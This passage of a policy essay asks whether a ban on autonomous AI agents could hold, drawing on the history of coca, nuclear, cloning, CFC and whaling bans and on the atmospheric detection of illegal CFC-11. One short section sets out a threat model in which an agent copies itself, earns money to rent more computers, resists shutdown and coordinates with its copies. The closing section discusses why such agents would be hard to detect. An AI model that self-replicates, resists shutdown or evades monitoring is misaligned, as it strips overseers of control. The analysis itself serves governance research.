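In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) replied that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain the jump, and that Chinese sales of gold and diamonds showed no similar break. They stressed that they had never called the sale the only cause. In the 2019 revision of their paper, still a working paper without peer review, they weighted sites by their average number of carcasses and still found a jump of 0.128. They also argued that prices are weak evidence, since easier smuggling lowers them while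 higher demand raises them.

Because of the dispute over weights, the claim that the sale increased poaching remains unproven, but neither side found the lasting fall that supporters of the sale had predicted. A ban on autonomous agents would begin with a large legal market in AI services. If agents can pass for legal services as easily as smuggled carvings passed for registered ones, that market will hide banned agents as well as reduce demand for them.

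### Coca moves across the Andes

A ban can also succeed in one place and fail overall. In the 1990s Peru and Bolivia grew most of the world's coca. Peru's air force began shooting down planes that carried semi-processed coca to Colombia, and this cut the price farmers received. Bolivia's army uprooted the crop. The United Nations drug office published these estimates of the area under cultivation.

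| Country | Hectares in 1995 | Hectares in 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 115,300 | 43,400 | −62% |
| Bolivia | 48,600 | 14,600 | −70% |
| Colombia | 50,900 | 163,300 | +221% |
| Total | 214,800 | 221,300 | +3% |

Officials in Peru or Bolivia could have reported success, but the total amount of coca grown barely changed. Drug-policy researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another swell. Traffickers still had customers, and because the raw drug accounts for so little of the retail price, they could afford to pay farmers in another country to plant more. Enforcement was only one cause of the shift. A fungus also damaged Peruvian crops, and Colombian traffickers had their own reasons to want a supply closer to home.

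Colombia then sprayed its fields from the air, and its coca area fell to about 48,000 hectares by 2013. This time, planting elsewhere in the Andes did not make up for the whole loss, so displacement is not always complete. But by 2023 Colombia had about 253,000 hectares, far more than in 2000.

A global ban works only if it reduces the total amount of the activity worldwide. Coca growers who move to another country need suitable land and several months to grow a new crop, whereas a developer could send an AI model there over the internet and rent computers to run it.

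### Where bans have held

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up those they inherited from the Soviet Union. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, nearly all other states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections.

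Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so his number was partly meant to persuade. American promises to defend allies and the high cost of a weapons programme also kept the number of nuclear states down. Security and prestige can strongly tempt states to acquire nuclear weapons, but the weapons have never had an ordinary commercial market. Even so, states willing to pay found a supplier in the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, whose network provided enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya reportedly paid the network about $100 million.

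Bans on human reproductive cloning have an even better record. Dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of people after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. It has also never been clear who would pay enough to make cloning a person worthwhile. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a clinic with that success rate would face miscarriages, sick infants and lawsuits. Fertility treatment, donated eggs and sperm, and adoption are good substitutes for most people who want a child and cannot conceive. Firms do clone dogs for bereaved owners where it is legal, at around $50,000 each.

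The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, nuclear power in some countries, and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. It lists human genetic engineering, nuclear weapons and CFCs (refrigerants that damage the ozone layer) only as plausible cases.

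Norms and cautious regulators stopped or delayed two activities with very large potential benefits. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says that cooling the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Testing covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers might have saved billions or trillions of dollars by speeding up the vaccines' approval. Korzekwa notes that regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well.

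But a technology can benefit society without earning much profit for the company that develops it. A firm that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited, and a drug maker might not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a month earlier. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects companies to find it easier to capture the value of AI. If so, these bans are weak evidence that a ban on agents would hold, and CFCs, which companies sold at a profit, are a better comparison.

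### Which bans people remember

Any list of bans is a biased sample, because failures such as Prohibition leave gangsters, court records and a repeal to write about, while successful prevention leaves almost nothing. A historian who studies the best-known bans will therefore probably underestimate how well bans work.

Selection bias can also make bans look more effective than they are. AI Impacts searches for cases of restraint, so its collection cannot show how often restraint fails. Some bans appear to work because hardly anyone wanted the forbidden thing, and others because violators hid what they were doing. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to develop them. Until defectors revealed the programme's scale, an observer could have counted the ban as a success.

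### Many small harms or one large one

Whether a ban has succeeded also depends on how harm grows with the number of violations. Some harms grow roughly in proportion. If illegal drinking falls to 10 per cent of its former level, liver disease and drunken violence should fall to about 10 per cent too. Korzekwa observes that most past technologies carried risks of this kind, so someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power plants about twice as bad as one. He warns that a single powerful AI system might pose a global risk, in which case even a regime as strict as the one for nuclear power would be inadequate.

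How much risk a ban removes depends on how dangerous each agent is, as well as on how many agents it stops. Suppose each agent has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe. If n agents are running, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 agents and p at 1 per cent, catastrophe is almost certain. A ban that stops 90 per cent of them leaves 100 agents and a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it removes only about a third of the risk. Stopping 99 per cent leaves 10 agents and a chance of just under 10 per cent. But if p is one in 100,000, then 1,000 agents carry a risk of about 1 per cent and 100 agents about 0.1 per cent, so a ban that stops 90 per cent of the agents removes about 90 per cent of the risk.

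One argument for classing rogue agents with cumulative harms is that most would be built to make money, through trading, fraud or unlicensed work. Each would control limited resources, and banks, rival firms and the police would act against it. Drexler hopes that people will have superhuman services to help contain dangerous agents, and good defences of this kind would make p small. On this view, a ban that stopped nine-tenths of rogue agents would be a great success.

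The opposite case is that, unlike a cask of illegal whisky, a capable agent might copy itself onto other computers, earn money to rent more, and resist attempts to shut it down. One undetected violation could then become thousands without anyone deciding to break the law again. An agent might also help someone make a weapon that kills on a large scale, and arresting people afterwards would not undo the deaths. The assumption of independence fails here too, since copies of one system share its goals and can work together.

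The right description depends on how capable the agents are compared with the defences against them, and that balance can change while the law stays the same. A level of leakage that a government could safely tolerate with today's agents might be far too high with later ones.

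## Why did the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals mostly hold?

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) were a profitable product with many lawful uses when governments agreed to ban them. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they cost little to make. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and electronics firms cleaned microchips with them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

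Governments responded in 1987 with a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Dugoua (2023) calculates in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. Smugglers continued part of the trade in the 1990s, and illegal production of CFC-11 was discovered in 2018, but CFCs never regained a mass market.

### What a cheat stood to gain

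The treaty limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Rich countries first promised to halve both by 1998. They tightened the target in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed to stop production by 1 January 1996, except for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

Firms could make the first cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, using them more efficiently or replacing aerosol cans with pump sprays, so they had little to gain from cheating. The timetable also applied to their competitors, so a company that invested in a substitute had less reason to fear that a rival would keep using CFCs and undercut it.

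Developing countries got ten more years for each step, and had until 2010 to stop production. This made it cheaper for them to join, but kept a large legal industry running after rich countries had closed theirs. China's output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). The agency is a campaign group whose investigators have posed as buyers of illegal refrigerants since the 1990s.

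UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the original treaty text, had an article on technical assistance but none on paying for conversion. In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay factories in poorer ones to convert or close. China and India joined the treaty only after that. The fund reduced what a government lost by complying, and a government that stopped complying risked losing future payments. In one agreement with the fund, China promised to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years before the treaty's deadline.

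Trade restrictions discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members and restrict imports of products that contained them. A manufacturer therefore could not move to a non-member country and keep supplying customers in member countries. It could sell only to other non-members, a market that shrank each time another country joined. The penalty for staying out grew with the membership, which included the largest producers and buyers from the start. Dugoua cites the economists Barrett, who suggested that these restrictions solved the treaty's enforcement problem, and Wagner, who argued that they brought almost every country in.

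The treaty also included a threat to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. Members later judged this impractical and never imposed the restrictions. A ban on agents would face a similar problem, because a customer who buys software from abroad may be unable to tell whether an agent wrote it.

Licensing, the last part of the design, was added only in 1997, when members agreed an amendment requiring each country to license its imports and exports of controlled chemicals, including recycled ones. Licensing lets customs officers seize a shipment because it has no licence, and it lets two governments compare their records. Both raise the probability of detection if officials carry out the checks. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business* reported that only 63 countries had ratified the amendment by 2001. *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders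 and colleagues, 2006) found that customs departments rarely, if ever, checked whether their import records matched the exporting country's records.

### Whether the substitutes came first

Chemists had long known roughly where to look for substitutes. Replacing some of the chlorine in a CFC with hydrogen gives an HCFC, which does less damage to ozone. Replacing all of it gives an HFC, which does not damage ozone. Inventors had patented such compounds since the 1930s, and manufacturers were already producing one, HCFC-22, on a large scale in the 1980s. For most of the others, they lacked a cheap production process, toxicity tests and equipment that could use them.

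Some manufacturers began researching substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and there was little sign that governments would force anyone to buy them. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market. In March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, it promised to stop making CFCs.

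Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch to substitutes, so the treaty was largely in their interest. But Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, said the treaty pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. If Sunstein is right, we can learn little from the treaty's success about banning a product that has no ready substitute.

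Dugoua tested these accounts by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 potential substitutes. She compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. There were few patents on the substitutes before 1987, and their number was not rising. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by about 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent. She also used a second method, which weights the comparison group to match the substitutes' earlier history, and found smaller increases of 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

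Dugoua found that patents on substitutes increased gradually after the treaty. If companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret, she argues, they would have rushed to file patents as soon as the treaty created a market. She also found a similar increase for substitutes that did not go into consumer products, so pressure from shoppers probably does not explain the rise.

Her evidence is weaker on whether the treaty itself caused the change. In March 1988 scientists firmly attributed the ozone hole over Antarctica to CFCs. Companies might then have expected strict national laws even without a treaty, and the increase in patents became statistically significant only in 1989. But the results count against the claim that companies already had finished substitutes. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the difficulty of replacing CFCs depended on their use. Spray cans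 had a cheap alternative in the 1970s, whereas substitutes for refrigeration and air conditioning took years to develop.

A substitute could cost several times as much as a CFC and still replace it, because the refrigerant is a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a refrigerator needs 200 grams of a CFC that costs $2 a kilogram, a substitute at five times the price adds $1.60 to the refrigerator's cost, although the manufacturer must also pay for a redesign.

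### A tax, a deadline and a black market

Old equipment was harder to deal with. Air conditioners leak and need refilling, and those designed for CFC-12, the most common refrigerant, could not use the new chemicals without modification. To encourage owners to switch, the United States introduced an excise tax on new CFCs in 1990. The tax rose from $1.37 a pound to $5.35 in 1995.

A 30-pound tank then sold for about $250, of which roughly $160 was tax, so the tax had nearly tripled the price. A black market appeared, although Miron judged from alcohol and cigarettes that taxes of this size need not create one. The Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*, which announced the first such prosecution in January 1995, linked the illegal trade to the tax and to tighter supply. Factories abroad were still making the same chemical legally, and smugglers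 who sold it at the American price could keep the money that legal sellers paid in tax.

CFCs remained much cheaper abroad after the United States ended production for ordinary domestic use. In January 1997 the Minnesota Daily reported that they sold for less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and for $13 to $20 on the American black market. The Environmental Investigation Agency quoted a Florida prosecutor as saying that CFCs were second only to cocaine in the value of contraband passing through the port of Miami.

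Many smugglers worked in the legal refrigerant business and used false paperwork. Some declared that a cargo was only passing through the United States on its way to Latin America, where CFCs were still legal, and then sold it to Americans. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way. EPA's *Freon Tax Fraud Scheme Leads to Indictment of Four in Miami* (1996) describes charges against three individuals and another firm, Refrigeration USA, for illegally importing over 4,000 tons and evading $22 million in tax.

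Smugglers also passed off new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty does not count recycled chemicals towards a country's limit. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, which was still making new CFCs and had no incentives for collecting old ones. A Chinese trader told undercover investigators that some customers asked for lower purity so that new CFCs would pass as used. As officials grew suspicious of recycled material, traders began labelling CFCs as HCFC-22, which was still legal, and hiding the cylinders behind a layer of genuine HCFC-22.

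The German company Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs from China, along with related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and claimed they came from recycled military stocks. CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe. At those prices, the mark-up on 650 tonnes would be about $21 million. A Belgian customer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders, had the contents tested and found them too pure to have been recycled. The company's director received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, about 1 per cent of that mark-up.

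Estimates of the size of the illegal trade vary widely. Brack and colleagues put it at up to 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide in the mid-1990s, or more than 12 per cent of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from the industry body EFCTC, gives up to 38,000 tons. Brack and colleagues' figure may be too low. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*, officials thought at least 20 million pounds, or about 9,000 tonnes, entered the United States in 1996. Industry analysts estimated that Europe's black market alone handled 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

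American officials had seized only 1.5 million pounds of the chemicals since 1994. If the 1996 figure and an earlier official estimate of 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes for 1994–95 are right, officials caught 3 or 4 per cent of what came in. Replacing what they lost would have raised smugglers' purchasing costs by only about 4 per cent.

Prosecutors had more effect. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or lost at trial between 1998 and mid-2003. They received a total of 76 years in prison, an average of under eight months each, and had to pay $70 million in fines and restitution. Since many ran legitimate businesses, a conviction could hurt them far more than a few months in prison.

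### The ageing fleet

Smuggling in the United States and Europe declined in the late 1990s. Brack and colleagues attribute this mainly to better enforcement and tighter rules, together with falling demand. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, but demand would have kept falling even if enforcement had not improved.

In 1997 about 80 million American vehicles still had air conditioners built for CFC-12. The Justice Department said converting one cost up to $300. Suppose a car needs three pounds of refrigerant at each refill and two more refills before its owner scraps it. Ignoring the small cost of the new refrigerant, a $300 conversion saves the owner money if CFC-12 costs more than $50 a pound. A smuggler cannot charge this owner more than that, however scarce CFCs become. If tougher penalties push the smuggler's costs above $50 a pound, the smuggler can no longer sell to this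 owner at a profit. Stricter enforcement can raise drug dealers' total revenue, but not smugglers' revenue once their customers have a cheaper alternative.

This price limit varies between customers. An owner who expects only one more refill would pay up to $100 a pound, so smugglers could charge the most for the oldest cars, which would be scrapped soonest. By the mid-1990s, manufacturers had switched new cars to HFC-134a. If owners scrapped or converted a tenth of the remaining old cars each year, 80 million would fall to 28 million after ten years. Drug dealers can recruit new users, but CFC smugglers mostly could not, because very few people were buying new machines that needed CFCs.

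A substitute limits what smugglers can charge, and demand that depends on old equipment ends when that equipment is no longer used. But smugglers can still profit if the substitute is expensive. In one case, they imported cylinders of the banned chemical CFC-12 labelled as its substitute, HFC-134a, and sold them at the substitute's price. At the time, a cylinder of HFC-134a cost $90 and one of CFC-12 cost $40.

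Demand for autonomous agents would not fall as old equipment wore out, because software doesn't wear out and businesses could keep finding new uses for it. Any limit on what illegal developers could charge would have to come mainly from legal AI services, if those can replace agents.

CFC smuggling moved to developing countries when their own limits began in 1999. Brack and colleagues estimated in 2006 that smugglers were moving 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year, or 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade. By then the whole market was much smaller, as reported world consumption had fallen from about 175,000 tonnes in 1997 to 66,000 in 2004.

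### Smuggling the replacements

The replacements have become contraband too. When rich countries began to phase out HCFCs, smugglers used the same false labels and transit papers. In 2010 American authorities acted against the Kroy Corporation for importing 418 tonnes of HCFC-22 worth almost $4 million. Governments are now also reducing HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

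The European Union began cutting its HFC supply through quotas in 2015. As it approached a 37 per cent cut in 2018, prices reached 6 to 13 times their 2015 level and smuggling surged. Authorities seized more than 918 tonnes between 2018 and 2020. In a 2022 operation led from Spain, authorities arrested 27 people and seized 111 tonnes of HFCs and ozone-depleting chemicals worth €11 million. Smuggling continues, but the amount that gets through can't be determined from seizures.

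An HFC manufacturer estimated in 2020 that a single illegal shipment into the EU could earn €200,000, while the fine could be as low as €5,000. If the fine were the only loss, a smuggler could get caught on 39 shipments out of 40 and still make a small profit. Authorities also confiscate the goods, so smugglers would break even with a smaller share of their shipments caught. When Poland and Bulgaria tightened their borders, Romania became an important entry point.

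The quotas also influence which gases people smuggle. They count each gas by its warming effect, so importing a kilogram of a strongly warming gas uses more quota than importing a kilogram of a weaker one. Smugglers therefore gain most from blends such as R-404A, which warms the climate 3,922 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. R-404A made up 35 per cent of global refrigerant seizures in 2020.

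The United States started later and learned from Europe's experience. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) sets out a system of tradable allowances to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. The government formed a task force on illegal imports that same year, as the system was being introduced. In the task force's first year, EPA cancelled allowances equivalent to over five million tonnes of carbon dioxide for suspected violations. An importer that loses its allowances also loses lawful sales, which can cost it far more than a €5,000 fine.

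## How was secret production of a banned chemical detected?

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues concluded in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that somebody was probably still making it. The team, most of whom worked with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, used measurements of the air at remote sites and had no informants or access to factories.

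### Accounting for a gas

CFC-11 has no natural source and spreads through the whole atmosphere. Sunlight destroys it only at high altitude, so it disappears slowly, at about 2 per cent a year according to the Associated Press (2018). Scientists can therefore estimate how much people release from a simple balance:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, people must have released 50,000 tonnes to make up the difference. If the total later falls by 35,000 tonnes a year and destruction has hardly changed, emissions must have risen to about 65,000 tonnes a year.

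The concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions rose from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

A change in the winds could have produced a similar slowdown. CFC-11 has to rise into the stratosphere before sunlight can destroy it, so if less air circulates up there, more of the gas survives. The team tested this by simulating the actual weather of those years with emissions held constant. The simulated concentration fell faster than the real one. The simulations also did not reproduce the observed 50 per cent increase in the gap between northern and southern hemisphere concentrations. New emissions in the north would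 widen that gap, because the gas takes time to cross the equator. But the winds did contribute to the slowdown, and the team warned that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half their estimate.

Old foam was also an unlikely source. In 2008 the world's existing foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, known as the bank, and 13,000 tonnes is less than 1 per cent of that. But if nobody was making new CFC-11, the share leaking out each year would have had to double over 15 years. If demolition were the cause, emissions should also have risen first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* reports that the treaty's technical advisers compared releasing 13,000 tonnes to disposing of 13 million large refrigerators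 every year.

Measurements from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii gave the first clue that the new CFC-11 emissions were coming from eastern Asia. In autumn, the air there carries pollution from Eurasia. Levels of two other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large quantities had risen and fallen together since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

### Why foam makers went back to CFC-11

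The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) sent undercover investigators to Chinese foam companies. EIA published *Blowing It* (2018) less than two months after the atmospheric study. That July, EIA told a treaty meeting that 18 of the 21 companies surveyed had confirmed using CFC-11. Laboratory tests later found the chemical in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

One company representative told the investigators that the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne more than CFC-11 and worked less well, according to *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*, a report in the refrigeration trade publication Cooling Post. HCFC-141b also does some damage to ozone, like other HCFCs, and China began phasing it out in 2013 under the Montreal Protocol. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes EIA's hypothesis that this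 phase-out, together with stricter fire and energy standards for buildings, drove up the price of HCFC-141b and tempted manufacturers to switch back to CFC-11. Similarly, tightening the rules on permitted AI services could make banned agents more attractive.

CFC-11 was easy to hide. Foam makers mix two liquids, and suppliers could sell one of them with the CFC-11 already blended in. One seller said the blend could be exported without a licence, and another company said exporters could label it as HCFC-141b. One factory kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" when inspectors came, and another said contacts in the local environmental office warned it of visits. The producers of CFC-11 moved from place to place. Companies that were caught faced confiscation and fines of 5,000 to 1 million yuan.

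EIA estimated from these conversations that Chinese foam makers had emitted 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year between 2012 and 2017, close to Montzka and colleagues' figure for the global increase. This agreement is limited evidence because Montzka and colleagues' range was wide, at 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes, and EIA had to extrapolate from a few companies to an industry made up mostly of small and medium-sized firms. But the interviews provided a motive and a use for the gas, which air samples could not.

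### Tracing the plumes

In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues located part of the increase using two stations much closer to the source, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma on a small Japanese island. Winds carry Chinese pollution to both. Instruments there measure the air often enough to record individual plumes as short peaks in concentration. Weather models then trace the air backwards to show which areas it crossed. Researchers can combine many such peaks to look for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the measurements.

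The team estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before 2013, give or take 3,000. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* attributes 40 to 60 per cent or more of the global rise to this increase. The treaty's scientific panel's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) puts eastern China's share less precisely, at 60 per cent, plus or minus 40 percentage points.

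Nobody has located the rest, if there was any. Few regions have downwind stations that can trace emissions this way, so a factory in an unmonitored region would add to the global total without being located. The method was also slow. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the public did not learn of it until 2018. Winds vary from year to year, so scientists needed several years of data to be confident that the slowdown was more than a temporary disturbance.

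The total amount of illegal emissions is also uncertain, because it depends on how much would have leaked from old foam and equipment anyway. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate excess emissions of 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes between 2012 and 2019. The low figure assumes that emissions would otherwise have kept declining gradually, as they did from 2002 to 2012. The high figure relies on industry records, which imply that old foam and equipment should have been leaking much less.

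### Denial, raids and falling emissions

China's delegates at the July 2018 treaty meeting welcomed the atmospheric study but denounced EIA's report as "baseless accusations" from unreliable sources. Their government had already begun checking the companies that EIA named. That August, a Chinese embassy spokesperson wrote to the Guardian that officials had found no CFC use at 12 of 19 companies, detected CFC-11 at one and were still investigating six, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. At the next full meeting of the treaty's members, in November, China called its system for monitoring ozone-depleting chemicals "extremely weak".

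By then inspectors had visited 1,172 companies across the country and found CFC-11 at ten of them. According to China's own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), six companies paid fines totalling 1.4 million yuan. Police and environmental officials also raided three hidden factories in 2018 and 2019, one behind a seafood-processing workshop and two in idle industrial buildings.

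The three factories held 43 tonnes of CFC-11 between them. EIA has said the emissions implied illegal production of roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. This is far more than the emissions themselves because most of the gas stays trapped in new foam. Inspectors counted the stock on site that day rather than a year's output, but the gap is so wide that they probably missed most of the producers or arrived after they had closed.

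*Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that a Chinese industry association still argued that significant use of CFC-11 was impossible, because companies had bought enough legal chemicals to account for all the foam they made. But purchase records would not show CFC-11 that suppliers had sold under another name. One company representative had told EIA that exporters could label foam ingredients containing CFC-11 as HCFC-141b.

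A court case cast more doubt on the association's claim. Cooling Post's *Jail for company boss in first Chinese CFC11 case* reports that an unannounced inspection in 2019 found that one firm, Minghe, had used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years. Chinese authorities had seized only 84 tonnes in all their CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018. If Minghe saved 1,000 yuan on each tonne, it gained about 280,000 yuan a year, more than the average fine of about 230,000 yuan paid by the six companies punished in 2018. The court punished Minghe more harshly, jailing its head and fining the company 700,000 yuan, and the authorities recovered more than 1.4 million yuan of profit.

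China also targeted the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, a by-product of making other chemicals. It ordered the plants that produce it to install continuous monitoring equipment, and from June 2019 it stationed inspectors at all 16 plants in two-week shifts. Watching 16 plants is far easier than searching for small factories that keep moving. Ten manufacturers of a legal refrigerant set up a fund that offered informants 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

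Global emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes (26 per cent) between 2018 and 2019, returning to their pre-2013 level. Eastern China's emissions were about 10,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. The delay would have been much longer if emissions had stayed high.

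The crackdown may not fully explain the fall in emissions. Factories that make CFC-11 usually make CFC-12 as well, and eastern China's CFC-12 emissions dropped suddenly in about 2016. Its carbon tetrachloride emissions started to fall in about 2017. Some producers may therefore have cut back before the scientists published anything, perhaps because of earlier inspections or market changes. EIA (2021) complained that nobody yet knew the exact scale of the emissions or how much CFC-11 remained in the bank.

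### Other gases

Scientists have since raised similar questions about other chemicals. Yang reports that rising levels of HFC-23 and methyl bromide in 2023 and 2024 brought China under suspicion again. HFC-23 is an unintended by-product of making HCFC-22, and a factory can break the rules by letting the gas escape to save the cost of destroying it. Methyl bromide levels are harder to interpret than CFC-11 levels because the oceans release methyl bromide naturally and the treaty still allows some uses. Carbon tetrachloride is also puzzling. Chipperfield and colleagues found that its global emissions hardly fell between 2010 and 2019 and had exceeded expectations for many years.

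China has meanwhile expanded its own monitoring. According to slides from FECO, the environment ministry's centre for international cooperation, China began building air-monitoring stations in 2021 and started checking factories' records of HFC-23. ChemRadar's *China Introduces New Regulations* (2026) reported in March that a ministry notice extends production permits to companies that make controlled chemicals as by-products. IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* adds that officials will use automated monitoring and compare data between agencies to find violators. These measures should help a government that wants to catch its own companies, but other countries would still need independent measurements in case it doesn't want to.

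### Could anyone detect an illegal agent this way?

Three conditions made it possible to detect the secret production of CFC-11. The production left a physical trace that the producers could not prevent, others could measure that trace without the producers' permission, and the government responsible was willing to act on the evidence.

An AI agent running on ordinary servers would largely fail the first condition. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does a lawful AI service, and a thousand chips translating documents may draw about as much power as a thousand chips running an agent. Scientists could treat unexplained CFC-11 emissions as a sign of cheating because nobody could lawfully make the chemical for ordinary use, whereas lawful computing is enormous and growing. CFC-11 also stays in the air for decades, while a computation leaves little except records that the operator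 may be able to delete. The agent's actions could leave more evidence, such as payments, messages and rented accounts, but an investigator would have to show that neither a person nor a permitted service was responsible.

The second condition can only partly be met. South Korea and Japan could sample Chinese pollution from their own islands, but the best evidence of what a program is doing is on computers that belong to its operator or a cloud provider. Outsiders can spot a large data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't tell from this what is running inside. Banks and websites that deal with an agent hold some independent records. A treaty could also require countries to let inspectors monitor AI chips, though this would work only as long as the host country kept cooperating.

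Whether a state acts depends on what it stands to lose. China risked its reputation by tolerating illegal CFC-11, and most of those who profited from it were small businesses that could use a legal substitute. A government might be much less willing to shut down AI agents that gave its companies or armed forces an advantage, particularly if the evidence against them was ambiguous.

Even where all three conditions hold, this kind of monitoring detects violations only when their total is large. Minghe used an average of about 280 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. If all of it had escaped into the air, it would have added less than half a per cent to global emissions, far too little for Montzka and colleagues to notice, because their estimate of the increase was uncertain by 5,000 tonnes. Inspectors caught the company by visiting it. If even one capable agent is too many, as some people think, inspections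 and informants would matter more than any global measurement. Informants are most useful when many people have to know about a crime. Making and selling illegal foam involved chemical producers, traders, factory workers and customers, whereas a developer with a copy of a suitable model might be able to run an agent alone.

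## What happens when states report their own compliance and grant their own exemptions?

The whaling treaty relied on each government to report its own catch and punish its own whalers. Unlike illegal CFC-11, which scientists could trace through the air without China's permission, the number of whales a ship killed was known only to the people on board until the 1970s. The Soviet Union took advantage of this to kill about 180,000 whales illegally. The treaty also let governments exempt themselves from rules they disliked. Norway, Iceland and Japan have used these exemptions to keep hunting whales lawfully, despite a ban on commercial whaling that took effect in the 1980s.

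### The rules before and after the ban

In 1946 fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling to conserve whales so that the industry could keep hunting them. They set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which limited the Antarctic catch, closed some areas and seasons, and protected rare species, calves, nursing mothers and whales below a minimum length. Whalers had to report the species, sex, length and location of every whale they killed.

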